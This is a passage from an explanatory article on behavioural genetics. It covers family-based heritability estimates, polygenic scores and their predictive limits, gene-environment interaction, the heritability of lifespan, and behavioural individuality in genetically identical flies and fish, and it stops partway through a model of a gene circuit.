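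Family-based DNA methods get round this problem by using the fact that a parent has two copies of each stretch of DNA and passes on one at random. Tan, Jayashankar and colleagues (2025), in *Family-GWAS reveals effects of environment and mating on genetic associations*, use the copy that the parent didn't pass on as a control. If that copy also predicts the child's schooling, the link must have another cause, because the child didn't inherit it. The cause is perhaps the home that the parents made, or the part of the country their ancestors came from. Subtracting such influences leaves the direct effect of the child's own DNA.

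Chance also decides how much DNA siblings share. On average they share half of the DNA that varies between people, with a standard deviation of about four percentage points, according to *Estimation of indirect genetic effects and heritability under assortative mating*. Nearly all pairs therefore share between 42 and 58 per cent. If the pairs who share more are also more alike, DNA is the likely reason, because the amount they share is random. This method, called sibling regression, needs very large samples because the amount varies so little. It also assumes that siblings' genes don't affect each other's traits. Valstad, Eilertsen and colleagues (2026) tested that assumption in Norwegian families in *Indirect genetic effects of siblings* and found no such effects on school performance.

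### What 347,630 genomes showed

By the 2010s, geneticists were puzzled by what they called missing heritability. Twin and family studies implied that genes accounted for a large share of the variation in most traits, but the variants they had found accounted for much less. Perhaps the rest was in rare variants that standard tests didn't measure, or the family studies were wrong.

Wainschtein, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for the missing heritability in the complete genomes of 347,630 unrelated people of European ancestry, all volunteers in the UK Biobank, a British health database. Their paper, *Estimation and mapping of the missing heritability of human phenotypes*, was first published online by *Nature* in November 2025. Earlier studies of this kind had about 25,000 genomes, and their margins of error were too wide to support many firm conclusions. The new study covered 34 traits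 and about 40 million variants, including some that appear in only one in 10,000 copies of the genome.

The team also made pedigree estimates from 171,446 pairs of relatives in the same database. On average, the whole-genome estimate recovered about 88 per cent of the pedigree estimate. Common variants, those with a frequency of at least one per cent, supplied 68 of those percentage points and rarer variants the other 20. These are some of the results:

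| Trait | Heritability from relatives | Heritability from whole genomes |
|---|---|---|
| Height | 88.2% | 70.9% |
| Schooling | 40.9% | 34.7% |
| Score on a short reasoning test | 40.5% | 32.8% |
| Ever smoked | 24.8% | 17.4% |
| Neuroticism | 21.2% | 18.5% |
| Number of children | 15.2% | 7.5% |

The figure of 88 per cent is a share of the heritability, which is itself only a share of the variation. Whole-genome heritability averaged 28 per cent across the 34 traits, so on average 72 per cent of the differences between people were not associated with the variants the team measured. The team started with 41 traits and kept those with a clear signal from rare variants, which it acknowledges may exaggerate their role.

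### Why the estimates for behaviour disagree

Twin studies usually give higher figures than these. Astral Codex Ten's *Missing Heritability* puts the typical twin estimate at about 60 per cent for adult IQ and 40 per cent for schooling. So the study by Wainschtein and colleagues closed most of the gap between DNA-based and pedigree-based estimates, but its estimates are still lower than the typical ones from twin studies.

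Gusev thinks twin studies roughly double the true heritability of traits, mainly by attributing the effects of shared environments to genes. In The Infinitesimal's *The missing heritability question is now (mostly) answered*, he compares average estimates from several methods. A family-based study in Iceland, a large sibling study and the UK Biobank genomes all gave averages of about 30 per cent. Studies of relatives gave 41 or 42 per cent, and twin studies of similar traits gave 50 to 60 per cent. The agreement among the first three is striking because their methods make very different assumptions. But they covered different sets of traits, many of them things like cholesterol and blood counts, so their average is weak evidence about intelligence.

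The case against the twin figure is strongest for schooling. Gusev cites a sibling regression with about 80,000 pairs that put the heritability of schooling at 7.6 per cent, with a standard error of 9.5 percentage points. That estimate is very imprecise and compatible with anything from zero to about 26 per cent, but the twin figure of 40 per cent is well outside that range.

He also points out how much the whole-genome estimates for schooling and reasoning depended on geography. They were 48 to 61 per cent before any adjustment, 40 to 43 per cent after adjusting for ancestry, and 32 to 34 per cent after adjusting for birthplace. The same adjustments made almost no difference to the estimates for height. Nobody knows whether the birthplace adjustment removed too little or too much.

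In *Family genetic designs in MoBa provide insights into health and functioning*, Corfield, Shadrin and colleagues (2026) studied a large group of Norwegian children whose parents had also given DNA. Common variants accounted for 31 per cent of the variation in national test results at age ten, and 22 per cent once the parents' DNA was taken into account. That is still a substantial direct effect, and it leaves out rare variants. The figure for height also fell, from 35 to 22 per cent, although with a wide margin of error. Because the drop was not confined to social traits, a social explanation for it is harder to accept.

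Turkheimer broadly agrees with Gusev about the twin figures and expects even 0.3 to turn out too high, though he says he has never expected the heritability of anything to be zero. He thinks two other problems matter more than the size of the number. Parents' IQs predict a child's IQ much better than the child's DNA does, and nobody can say how genetic differences produce differences in behaviour. He writes that if you asked how your IQ would change with some particular set of other genes, the answer would be almost entirely that we don't know.

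Defenders of the higher figures have a good argument that intelligence is poorly measured. The UK Biobank's reasoning test has 13 questions and takes a few minutes, and people who take it twice often get rather different scores. This random error adds to the total variance but not to the genetic variance, so it lowers the heritability. Astral Codex Ten's *The Good News Is That One Side Has Definitively Won The Missing Heritability Debate* reports a correction by two writers on the hereditarian side. They divide the heritability estimate by the test's reliability, about 0.61, and get about 55 per cent. The correction is standard and probably fair. It raises the heritability of schooling much less, because most people correctly remember how long they stayed in education.

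Defenders can point to studies of schooling that allow for people's choice of partners. *Understanding indirect assortative mating and its intergenerational consequences for educational attainment* models this choice in extended families and still finds a heritability of 41 per cent. However, such a model relies on assumptions to separate genes from family environment, and the sibling method was designed to avoid relying on them.

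Visscher (2026), in *In Defence of Behavioral Genetics*, makes a more general case, objecting that critics accept the methods of quantitative genetics for every trait in every species except human behaviour. He is a co-author of both the UK Biobank study and the schooling study by Okbay and colleagues. Dog breeders have selected for herding and guarding, and foxes become tamer over generations of selection, so genetic variation in behaviour exists in other mammals. His argument rules out a heritability of zero, but it doesn't show whether the figure is closer to 10 or 60 per cent.

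Twin estimates are also higher than estimates from the UK Biobank for traits such as white blood cell count. Astral Codex Ten argues that the usual social explanations don't fit here, because people don't choose spouses by their white blood cell count and parents seem unlikely to influence it through teaching. On present evidence, the direct effect of genes on schooling is probably well below the twin estimate. The heritability of adult intelligence is still unsettled, because no large family-based study has measured it.

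### Building a polygenic score

A polygenic score turns results like these into a prediction for one person. Researchers build one in three steps:

1. For each of millions of variants, they estimate how much the trait changes with each copy, after adjusting for sex, year of birth and broad patterns of ancestry.
2. They shrink the estimates, because many are mostly noise and neighbouring variants tend to travel together.
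3. For a new person, they multiply the number of copies of each variant (0, 1 or 2) by its estimated effect, and add up the results.

If the score used three variants, with effects of 1.4, −0.9 and 3.5 weeks of schooling, someone with two copies of the first, one of the second and none of the third would score 2.8 − 0.9 + 0, or 1.9 weeks. Okbay and colleagues' score uses about 1.1 million variants.

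A polygenic score based on about 3 million people explained an average of 13% of the variation in years of schooling among Americans who had not contributed to the estimates. It explained 12% for people over 50 and 16% for a younger group. Earlier scores explained 3% with a sample of 127,000 people and 10% with 1.1 million, so nearly tripling the larger sample added only about three percentage points.

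Much of this prediction does not come from the person's own DNA. When Okbay and colleagues took the parents' scores into account, the association with schooling fell by about half. R² depends on the square of the association, so the direct part of R² is about a quarter of the total, or 0.03 to 0.04. Bigger samples of unrelated people won't fix this. Tan and colleagues found that the direct effects of variants on schooling correlate at about 0.69 with the effects that ordinary studies estimate. *Interpreting population and family-based genome-wide association studies in the presence of confounding* (Veller and Coop, 2023) shows that even family-based estimates can pick up the effects of other variants, and that these small errors can build up in a score.

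*Within- and between-family genetic effects on educational achievement* (2026) studied 8,115 fraternal twins from Britain, the United States, Sweden and Germany. It attributes between 10 and 65 per cent of the polygenic scores' predictions to environmental confounding, depending on the sample, with no clear pattern by school system or age.

Scores for cognitive ability hold up better within families. *Interpreting Polygenic Prediction of Cognitive Ability* (2026), by a company's researchers, reports an R² of 0.16 on the UK Biobank reasoning test, where earlier scores had not passed 0.10. Comparing 4,642 pairs of siblings reduced the association only slightly, from 0.41 to 0.36, which corresponds to an R² of about 0.13. The researchers kept part of the method secret because the company sells the score, so outsiders can't rebuild it. When they repeated the analysis with a score based on public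 data, it also held up well within families.

The company's score works less well for people whose ancestors were not European, because nearly all the training data came from Europeans. Among African American children, its association with test results was about two-thirds as strong as among European Americans, so its R² was less than half as large.

How well genes predict IQ also depends on age. The Wellcome Sanger Institute's *Links between genetics and cognition change across childhood* describes a study of 6,495 British children who took IQ tests at ages 4, 8 and 16. Common variants predicted IQ better as the children grew older, while the link between IQ and rare, damaging variants weakened.

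### From R² to one person

IQ scores follow a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. With no information about someone, the best guess at their score is 100, and 95 per cent of people score within about 29 points of that, between 71 and 129.

A polygenic score moves the guess and narrows the range. Let r be the square root of R², and let z be the number of standard deviations by which the person's score is above average. Then:

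predicted value = 100 + 15 × r × z

standard deviation of the errors = 15 × √(1 − R²)

If a polygenic score has an R² of 0.10, its correlation with the trait is about 0.32. On a scale with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, someone whose score is one standard deviation above average, higher than about 84 per cent of people, has a predicted value of 105. The prediction errors have a standard deviation of 15 × √0.9, or 14.2, so the 95 per cent range is 28 points either side of the prediction, from 77 to 133. Without the score, the range would be 29 points either side of 100, from 71 to 129.

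Another way to judge a score is to pick two people at random and ask how often the one with the higher score also has the higher trait. If the score and the trait both follow bell curves, the answer is:

probability = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

Guessing would be right half the time. With an R² of 0.10, the score is right in about 60 per cent of pairs.

| R² | 95% range around the prediction | Pairs in which the higher score has the higher trait |
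|---|---|---|
| 0 (no score) | ±29 points | 50% |
| 0.10 | ±28 points | 60% |
| 0.33 | ±24 points | 69% |
| 0.50 | ±21 points | 75% |
| 0.80 | ±13 points | 85% |

Siblings are harder to tell apart, because their scores differ less and only direct genetic effects help to predict the difference between them. The results of Okbay and colleagues suggest a direct association with schooling of about 0.18. If that is right, and siblings' schooling correlates at about 0.4, the sibling with the higher score gets more schooling in only about 55 per cent of pairs.

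Even a weak score can separate groups. With an R² of 0.10, the tenth of people with the highest genetic scores would average about 17 points more than the tenth with the lowest. A random member of the top group would do better than a random member of the bottom group about four times in five. Okbay and colleagues found that 71 per cent of the top tenth in their younger American sample had a college degree, compared with 7 per cent of the bottom tenth. They nevertheless concluded that the score can't meaningfully predict how much schooling an individual will get, because people with the same score differ so much.

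Better data will improve these scores, but as Visscher notes, heritability sets an upper limit on how well they can predict. If the UK Biobank figure of 0.33 for the reasoning test is right, even a perfect polygenic score would leave a range of 24 points either side of its prediction. The psychologist Arthur Jensen's estimate of 0.8 for IQ, among the highest anyone has proposed, would leave 13 points either side, so someone with an average polygenic score could have an IQ anywhere from 87 to 113.

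Height is one of the most heritable traits, and it is much easier to measure than intelligence. Men's heights have a standard deviation of about 7 centimetres. A genetic score that captured all of the 71 per cent of variation in height that Wainschtein and colleagues attributed to genes would predict a man's height to within about 7 centimetres, so a man with a predicted height of 178 centimetres could easily be 172 or 184.

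## How does the environment change what genes predict?

Every heritability estimate and polygenic score comes from people who lived in a particular place and time. In another environment the same genes can lead to very different outcomes. The standard example is phenylketonuria (PKU), which affects about one baby in 10,000 in Europe. These babies have faults in both copies of the gene for an enzyme that breaks down phenylalanine, an amino acid in nearly all protein, including the protein in milk. On an ordinary diet, phenylalanine builds up in the blood and damages the growing brain, leaving most children severely disabled. Children who start a low-phenylalanine diet in the first weeks of life and stay on it usually have intelligence in the normal range.

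Horst Bickel and other doctors in Birmingham, England, tried the low-phenylalanine diet in the early 1950s on a two-year-old girl who could not stand, walk or talk. Over the following months she learned to crawl and stand. When the doctors put phenylalanine back into her food, without telling her mother, she lost those gains within days, though her genes had not changed.

A genotype's reaction norm is the curve of outcomes it produces across a range of environments. On a graph of children's later IQ against the phenylalanine in their diet, the line for most children is flat across all ordinary diets. For a child with PKU, the line starts at nearly the same height and then falls steeply as phenylalanine increases. How much PKU lowers a child's IQ therefore depends on what the child eats.

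Genetic determinism is true of a trait only if its reaction norms are flat, meaning that each genotype produces the same outcome in every environment. For people with 40 or more CAG repeats in the Huntington's gene, the reaction norm for developing the disease is flat in every environment observed so far. For most human behaviour, the reaction norms are unknown, because measuring them would require raising many genetically identical people in different environments.

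### When the effects don't add up

The simplest way to combine the two influences is to add them. Anreiter (2017), in *Gene Environment Interplay and Individual Differences in Behavior*, calls this the G+E model, and describes how early statisticians used it to replace the choice between nature and nurture. In its simplest form, with G for a person's genetic score and E for some measure of their environment, it is:

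trait = b₁G + b₂E

A gene-environment interaction is a case in which the effect of a genetic difference depends on the environment. The usual way to allow for it is to add a third term:

trait = b₁G + b₂E + b₃(G × E)

If b₃ is zero, the reaction norms of different genotypes are parallel lines. If it isn't, they fan out or cross.

The Infinitesimal's *Gene-environment interactions* uses eyesight as an example. In a bad school, teachers overlook children with genetically poor sight, who then fall behind. In a good school, these children get free eye tests and glasses and do fine. Suppose a variant that causes poor sight sets a child back ten weeks of schooling in a bad school and has no effect in a good one. If half of children go to each kind of school, a model without a gene-environment interaction term will estimate that the variant sets a child back five weeks, which is wrong for every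 child.

In that example, the school strengthens or weakens the effects of all the genes for eyesight together. Other environments may affect each gene differently. Drinking alcohol, for instance, might increase the influence of some variants on body weight and reduce that of others. Some conditions increase the effects of genes and environment by the same proportion, so differences between people grow while heritability stays the same.

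As the peanut allergy example showed, the twin method can mistake interactions for genetic effects. Suppose that, besides A for genes and C for the shared home, a share I of the variation comes from interactions between the two. Identical twins share all of I and fraternal twins share half of it, so the expected correlations become:

- identical twins: A + C + I
- fraternal twins: ½A + C + ½I

Doubling the difference gives A + I, so the twin method counts the whole interaction as genetic. The Infinitesimal checked this by simulating a trait with 20 per cent of its variation from additive genetic effects and 10 per cent from the shared home, then adding interactions that each explained 5 per cent. With three interactions, the twin method gives a heritability of 35 per cent, but a genetic score could still predict only 20 per cent. This might account for part of the gap between twin and DNA-based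 estimates, though nobody knows how much.

### When genes and environments go together

People's genes can also be correlated with their environments. *From Genome-Wide to Environment-Wide* distinguishes passive, active and evocative forms of this gene-environment correlation. The correlation is passive when parents' genes shape the home in which they raise their children, who inherit some of the same genes. It is active when people seek out surroundings that suit them, and evocative when other people respond to their traits, as when a teacher offers a child special tutoring. Researchers have found gene-environment correlations for how long mothers breastfeed, which schools children attend and where people choose to live.

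Adding up a genetic part and an environmental part goes wrong here too, because the variance of the sum has an extra piece:

variance of trait = variance of G + variance of E + 2 × covariance of G and E

The covariance between genes and environment is due to both. If each copy of a variant makes a child enjoy books slightly more, which adds one week of schooling, and adults respond by lending the child more books, which adds two more, a genetic study would find an effect of three weeks per copy. The variant causes all three, but two of them would disappear if adults lent every child the same number of books.

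With passive correlation, the child's variant may not cause the difference at all. That is why the association between polygenic scores and schooling halved when Okbay and colleagues took parents' DNA into account.

Including a measure of the environment in the model can bias the estimate of a genetic effect. If a school admits only children who are either very able or very rich, its less able pupils will mostly be rich, even if ability and money are unrelated in the town as a whole. A researcher who compares only pupils at that school will therefore find that those with high genetic scores tend to come from poorer families, and will underestimate the score's effect unless the data also include family wealth.

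### How safety changes the heritability of lifespan

Lifespan shows how much the environment can alter heritability. Twin studies have usually put the heritability of human lifespan at 20 to 25 per cent, and two large studies of family trees put it at 6 to 16 per cent. Shenhar, Pridham and colleagues (2026), in *Heritability of intrinsic human life span is about 50%*, argue that these figures are low because many people in the studies died of extrinsic causes (accidents and infections) rather than intrinsic ones (ageing and internal disease).

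In an invented population, half the people have genes that lead to death at 70 on average, and the other half at 90, with a standard deviation of 10 years in each group. The variances between and within the groups are both 100, so the correlation between identical twins' ages at death is 100/(100 + 100), or 0.5. If one person in ten, whatever their genes, instead dies in an accident at 30, the averages fall to 66 and 84, which reduces the variance between the groups to 81. The early deaths also raise the average variance within the groups to 324, so the correlation falls to 81/(81 + 324), or 0.2.

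Shenhar and colleagues had no causes of death for the older twins, so they couldn't simply remove the accidents and infections. They estimated them with a model instead. It divides a person's risk of dying at age t into two parts:

m(t) = m_ex + f(t)

Here m_ex is a constant extrinsic risk and f(t) is a risk that rises with age. For Danes born between 1870 and 1900, m_ex was about 4 in 1,000 per year, enough on its own to kill about 18 per cent of people between the ages of 15 and 65. The team then went through these steps:

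1. They fitted the model to national death rates for the right birth years.
2. They let one feature of ageing vary from person to person, gave identical twins the same value, and adjusted the amount of variation until the simulated twins were as alike as the real ones.
3. They gave fraternal twins values with a correlation of 0.5.
4. They set m_ex to zero, left everything else alone, and calculated the heritability again from the age of 15.

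They did this with two models of ageing. One is a flexible curve that fits mortality data well. In the other, damage builds up faster than the body can clear it.

| Data | Born | Heritability as recorded | Without extrinsic deaths (damage model / curve) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danish twins, 2,872 pairs | 1870–1900 | 23% | 57% / 47% |
| Swedish twins, 9,880 pairs | 1886–1925 | 35% | 56% / 56% |
| Swedish twins, some raised apart, 1,042 pairs | 1900–1935 | 33% | 53% / 47% |
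| Siblings of American centenarians, 2,092 people | 1873–1910 | none | 62% / 45% |

Their combined estimate is 55 per cent, with a standard error of one percentage point. That error greatly understates the real uncertainty, because the two models differ by ten points for the same Danish twins. The Swedish twins in the third row had all lived to at least 61. Removing extrinsic deaths in the curve model left their heritability at 33 per cent. It rose to 47 per cent only when the team extended the calculation to deaths from age 15, although the data include none before 61.

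Outside experts also urged caution. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Human life expectancy is more hereditary than previously thought* (2026), the demographer Tim Riffe points out that "extrinsic" in the main model means a background risk that is the same at every age. Demographers usually use the word for deaths from external or behavioural causes, which depend heavily on age and social conditions. When the team let extrinsic risk rise with age, the result changed by less than one per cent, but they still inferred the extrinsic deaths from the shape of a curve. The actuary Jesús Adrián Álvarez notes that nobody observes intrinsic mortality directly either.

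In Scientific American's *How long you live may depend much more on your genes*, the Danish twin researcher Kaare Christensen says that "in the real world, people die from both kinds of death". He sees no conflict between the estimates of 25 and 55 per cent, because they measure different things. Uri Alon, the study's senior author, replies that the higher figure is more relevant to people born today, who face much less extrinsic risk. Both seem right, since the old figure describes Danes born in the 1870s reasonably well, and the new one is an estimate for a population that has almost eliminated accidents and infections.

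The best evidence that a safer environment raises the heritability of lifespan comes from estimates that don't use models to remove extrinsic deaths. Shenhar and colleagues divided Swedish twins born between 1900 and 1935 into three groups by year of birth. Between the earliest and latest groups, extrinsic mortality fell to about a third and the uncorrected heritability roughly doubled. The groups are small, so the doubling is imprecise, but Swedish genes cannot have changed much in 35 years, which suggests that the environment caused the rise.

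A safer environment can raise heritability without any change in genes. Treating PKU lowers heritability, because it removes a difference that genes used to make. High heritability therefore doesn't mean the environment has stopped mattering, and is sometimes a sign that it has improved for everyone.

Even if lifespan were 55 per cent heritable, genes would predict one person's lifespan only roughly. If lifespans had a standard deviation of 12 years, a perfect genetic score would predict a person's age at death to within about 16 years.

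### Looking for sensitivity genes in identical twins

If some people's genes make them more sensitive to their surroundings, identical twins with those genes should differ more from each other than other identical twins do. Assary, Coleman and colleagues (2025), in *Genetics of monozygotic twins reveals the impact of environmental sensitivity*, used this idea to search the genome. They combined 11 studies, totalling 10,896 pairs of identical twins, and looked at seven traits: symptoms of ADHD, anxiety and depression, autistic traits, psychotic-like experiences, neuroticism and wellbeing. For each pair, they calculated the difference between the twins' scores, ignoring which twin scored higher, then tested whether pairs with a particular variant had larger differences.

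They reported 13 significant results, of which only two were single variants. Two more were genes, and nine were sets of genes with related functions. One variant, found in about three per cent of copies of the genome, was associated with differences in adults' anxiety. Each copy went with an increase of 0.44 standard deviations in the difference between twins. The other variant, for wellbeing, had an effect of 0.16. By the usual formula, they account for about 1.1 and 0.5 per cent of the variation in how much twins differ. These are probably overestimates, because chance tends to have exaggerated the effects of variants that pass a strict test in a small sample, and the anxiety result comes from only 3,033 pairs. The threshold was also not adjusted for testing seven traits, and the wellbeing variant would not pass an adjusted one.

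Together, common variants accounted for 0 to 18 per cent of the variation in twin differences, depending on the trait, and none of these estimates was clearly above zero. The evidence was stronger that variants that raise the risk of depression were also associated with larger differences in depression between adult twins, though not between children. This may be because people at low genetic risk have depression scores near zero, which leaves little room for twins to differ. Simulations by Assary and colleagues suggest that their way of rescaling the scores makes this explanation less likely.

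Differences between identical twins also reflect measurement error and chance, so they are a rough guide to sensitivity. The sample is the largest of its kind but still small for this purpose. The Infinitesimal gives the example of a trait with 1,000 relevant variants, in which ordinary genetic effects account for 20 per cent of the variation and interactions for 2 per cent. Researchers would need about 500,000 people for an even chance of detecting a typical variant's ordinary effect, and five million to detect its interaction.

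### When genetic associations stop replicating

Interactions this hard to detect could still spoil a prediction. In *Simulated nonlinear genetic and environmental dynamics of complex traits*, Hunter, McKee and Turkheimer (2022) used simulations to find out when that happens. In their model, genes and environments pull on a person's trait rather as planets pull on each other. Each gene pulls the trait towards a fixed point. The environment and the trait pull on each other, so people partly drift into surroundings that suit them. Some genes also pull harder when a certain environment is close, just as a genetic liability to alcoholism has no effect on drinking until the person first tries alcohol.

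The researchers simulated 10,000 people with 1,000 variants each, and then analysed them with the methods that geneticists use on real people. They kept the ordinary genetic effects the same and varied the strength of the interactions:

| Strength of interactions compared with ordinary genetic effects | Variants detected | R² of a polygenic score in new people |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 26 | just over 0.20 |
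| 4 times | 4 | close to 0 |
| 7 times | 0 | close to 0 |

In all three cases, a score seemed to get better as the researchers added variants, when they tested it on the people used to build it. When interactions were strong, the score failed in anyone else, and estimates of heritability from unrelated people fell from about 80 per cent towards zero, although the ordinary genetic effects were still there.

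In this model, associations fail to replicate when interactions are several times stronger than ordinary effects and each person meets a different mix of environments. This doesn't show that any real trait works this way. The evidence for schooling is against it, because the score that Okbay and colleagues built predicted schooling in people whose data they had not used. Weaker interactions could still be common. In *A simulation study of gene-by-environment interactions in GWAS implies ample hidden effects*, Marigorta and Gibson (2014) simulated a trait with 2,500 variants and had a modern lifestyle raise the effects of up to a fifth of them by 5 to 100 per cent. Even changes of this size can be hard to see when researchers test variants one at a time.

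### Does a polygenic score work equally well for everyone?

Like the commercial score for cognitive ability, other polygenic scores work less well for people whose ancestors were not European. Mostafavi, Harpak and colleagues (2020), in *Variable prediction accuracy of polygenic scores within an ancestry group*, give examples from earlier work. Scores built from British data had an R² of about 0.11 for height in Britain and 0.03 in Japan. A score for schooling built from people of European descent had an R² of 0.106 among European Americans and 0.016 among African Americans. One reason has little to do with environments. Most variants in a score are markers that people tend to inherit together with the variants that affect the trait, and these pairings differ between populations.

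Mostafavi and colleagues studied only the 337,536 people whom the UK Biobank classed as White British, to separate the effect of circumstances from that of ancestry. They built genetic scores using some of these people and tested them on others, grouped by sex, age or neighbourhood deprivation. The score for blood pressure was 1.15 times as accurate for women as for men, measured by the R² it added. The score for body mass index was 1.4 times as accurate in the youngest quarter as in the oldest, and the score for schooling was twice as accurate in the most deprived quarter as in the least deprived. That twofold gap in accuracy is about as large as the average gap between Europeans and East Asians.

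Some groups' environments seem to strengthen many genetic effects at once, like the school that fails to give out glasses. The same variants seemed to matter in every group, with larger effects where the scores were more accurate. The simplest explanation would be that more varied environments dilute the same genetic effects in some groups, but then heritability should have fallen as total variation rose, and it rose or stayed the same.

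*Three open questions in polygenic score portability* reports that a person's genetic distance from the people used to build a polygenic score only weakly predicts how accurate the score will be for that person, and that socioeconomic measures predict it about as well. *Dissecting the Predictive Accuracy of Polygenic Indexes for Behavioral Phenotypes* compares 54 traits and finds that accuracy carries over to other ancestries least well for behavioural and social traits.

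The accuracy of genetic prediction can also change within one country over a few decades. *Genetic associations with education have increased and are patterned by socioeconomic context* compares Britons born in 1946, 1958 and 1970. The share who got a degree rose from 9 to 31 per cent, and genetic scores predicted schooling better in the later groups. This is a problem for using scores at birth, because a person's score stays the same but its accuracy depends on what schools and universities are like twenty years later.

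The evidence on class is less consistent than Mostafavi and colleagues' result suggests. In *Sources of Inequality at Birth*, Biroli, Martin-Bassols and colleagues (2026) studied 45 traits in three long-running studies of older people in the United States and England. They used the equation with the G × E term and measured the environment by parents' education and father's occupation. A genetic score one standard deviation higher went with 0.21 standard deviations more education, and a family background one standard deviation higher went with 0.34 more. The interaction was −0.003, indistinguishable from zero. Across the 45 traits, five interactions were significant by the ordinary test, when chance alone would produce about two, and none remained significant after correction for the number of tests.

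Part of the disagreement probably comes from measuring class at different ages. Mostafavi and colleagues used the neighbourhoods where people lived as adults, which depend partly on how much schooling they had. Grouping people by neighbourhood therefore also partly groups them by schooling, the outcome being predicted. Biroli and colleagues avoided this problem by using parents' class, so their results are better evidence about whether a richer home changes what genes predict. Those results suggest that across ordinary families it changes very little, so simply adding the effects of genes and home works well.

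Biroli and colleagues accept that their genetic scores are imprecise and that broad social class may be the wrong thing to measure. Severe poverty or abuse might interact with genes even if ordinary differences in class do not. Their method would not have found PKU, because PKU involves one gene and one nutrient and affects one baby in 10,000.

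## Why do genetically identical individuals differ?

Identical twins who grow up in the same home still turn out different. Neither their genes nor anything in the home that affects both of them alike can explain this. One possible cause is developmental noise, which is chance variation in development that comes from neither genes nor any identifiable environmental difference. It is hard to study in people because nobody can raise human twins in identical conditions, but biologists can come much closer with animals.

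### Flies that walk straight and flies that wander

In *A neurodevelopmental origin of behavioral individuality in the Drosophila visual system* (2020), Linneweber, Andriatsilavo and colleagues traced a difference in the behaviour of fruit flies to a chance difference in their brains. They put one fly at a time in an arena with a black stripe on either side. A trench of water kept the fly from reaching the stripes, so it walked back and forth between them. Some flies kept to a nearly straight line and others wandered widely. Each fly tended to keep its own style. When the team tested the same flies on three days, their scores on any two days correlated at about 0.75.

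Genes did not seem to be responsible for the differences between flies. Two strains made almost genetically uniform by 20 generations of inbreeding varied as much from fly to fly as an ordinary laboratory strain. When the team mated the straightest walkers with each other and the widest wanderers with each other, the two sets of offspring wandered equally on average and varied equally from fly to fly.

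The difference came from the dorsal cluster neurons, a group of cells that link the two sides of the visual system. Each one sends a long fibre across the brain to one of two areas. As the neurons grow, they inhibit their neighbours from taking the same route, and chance affects which route each cell takes. The number of fibres that reach one of the areas, the medulla, therefore often differs between the left and right sides.

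The team filmed 103 flies, then examined their brains. Flies with more lopsided wiring walked straighter. The correlation between lopsidedness and wandering was −0.67, so lopsidedness accounted for about 45 per cent of the variation in wandering. The team had compared 36 measures of behaviour with 37 of anatomy, making 1,332 pairs in which a correlation could arise by chance. But with 103 flies, chance alone would rarely produce a correlation stronger than 0.4.

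Two kinds of experiment suggest that the wiring causes the behaviour. When Linneweber and colleagues silenced the neurons with a toxin, the correlation disappeared. When they made the flies' vision lopsided by covering one eye, the 20 flies that had wandered most walked straighter. Some of that improvement would have happened anyway, because animals picked for an extreme result tend to be less extreme the next time, but the improvement also showed up across all 79 flies in the experiment. Making the neurons themselves asymmetrical also improved the flies' aim.

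A researcher could have predicted nearly half of the differences in how straight these flies walked by examining one circuit in their brains, but almost none by sequencing their genomes. The same seems to be true of other behaviour. *A neural correlate of individual odor preference in Drosophila* reports that small differences in the connections between smell neurons are correlated with a fly's preference between two unpleasant odours.

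### Clones in separate tanks

The Amazon molly is a small, all-female freshwater fish. A female needs sperm from a related species to start her eggs developing, but her young are clones of her. They are born live and need no care, so researchers can isolate each one on the day of its birth.

In *Behavioural individuality in clonal fish arises despite near-identical rearing conditions*, Bierbach, Laskowski and Wolf (2017) put 31 genetically identical newborn mollies in separate compartments, with sponge walls that let water through but kept the fish from seeing each other. Another 31 spent their first week in groups of four before being separated, and 32 more spent their first four weeks in such groups. At seven weeks, the team put each fish into an open tank four times and measured how far it swam in five minutes.

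Lasting differences between the isolated fish accounted for about 30 per cent of the variation in how far they swam. Most of the rest came from the same fish swimming different distances from one test to the next. Early contact with other fish made no detectable difference. The clones varied about as much as non-clonal fish of a parent species that the team had measured in a similar way.

To find out when the differences begin, Laskowski, Bierbach and colleagues isolated 26 genetically identical newborn fish and photographed them every three seconds during the day for ten weeks (*The emergence and development of behavioral individuality in clonal fish*, 2022). On the first day, consistent differences between the fish already accounted for 65 per cent of the variation in their hourly swimming speed. These differences predicted how the fish swam ten weeks later, and they widened over time.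 This suggests that something before birth starts the differences and something afterwards amplifies them. An active fish might have experiences that make it more active still.

Genetically identical fish also differ in how they reproduce. Scherer, Ehlman and colleagues (2023), in *Reproductive individuality of clonal fish raised in near-identical environments*, followed 34 clones as they produced 2,522 young in 152 broods over 280 days. Some fish consistently had larger young or larger broods than others. Differences between mothers accounted for about 40 per cent of the variation in the size of young and 18 per cent of the variation in brood size. These figures fell to 13 and 8 per cent when the team allowed for the mother's size, the age at which she began to breed, and the trade-off between the number and size of young. Fish that spent more time feeding in their first four weeks grew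 larger, and larger fish had larger young.

Bierbach and colleagues mention that the tanks differed slightly in temperature, smells and the position of food, so chance may not explain all of the variation. In a newer and larger study, *Born This Way*, Gallagher, Perkes and colleagues (2026) tracked 107 clones from 13 mothers for four weeks. About half lived in water that smelled of a predator. These fish swam more slowly and spent more time near shelter, but they differed from one another as much as the other fish did.

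A fish's mother accounted for a surprisingly large share of the variation in swimming speed, about 66 per cent, though the estimate is rough and could be anywhere from 37 to 89 per cent. In the study of 26 fish, which came from only eight mothers, the mother had made no detectable difference. Part of what had looked like chance was therefore probably due to something mothers passed on besides genes, such as nutrients or hormones in the egg. The mother's own swimming speed did not predict her offspring's, so nobody knows what that something was.

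By contrast, the mother accounted for only 2 per cent of the variation in time spent near shelter, and lasting differences between individual fish accounted for 27 per cent. Chance before birth may still explain those lasting differences.

Marbled crayfish reproduce without males, and their offspring are clones that also differ from one another. Vogt, Huber and colleagues raised clones together and found differences between them at every stage of life (*Production of different phenotypes from the same genotype in the same environment*, 2008). They suggest that chemical patterning in the embryo starts the differences, and that feedback involving behaviour and metabolism later reinforces them.

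### One set of genes, two outcomes

A small gene circuit shows how the same genes and conditions can lead to different results. Gene X makes a protein that represses gene Y, and gene Y makes a protein that represses gene X. If x and y are the amounts of the two proteins in a cell, a simple model is:

dx/dt = 4/(1 + y²) − x

dy/dt = 4/(1 + x²) − y

The first term in each equation is the rate at which the cell makes the protein. It is 4 when the other protein is absent and falls as that other protein builds up. The second term is the rate at which the cell loses the protein.

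The amounts stop changing when production equals loss, which means that x(1 + y²) = 4 and y(1 + x²) = 4. Subtracting one equation from the other gives:

(x − y)(1 − xy) = 0

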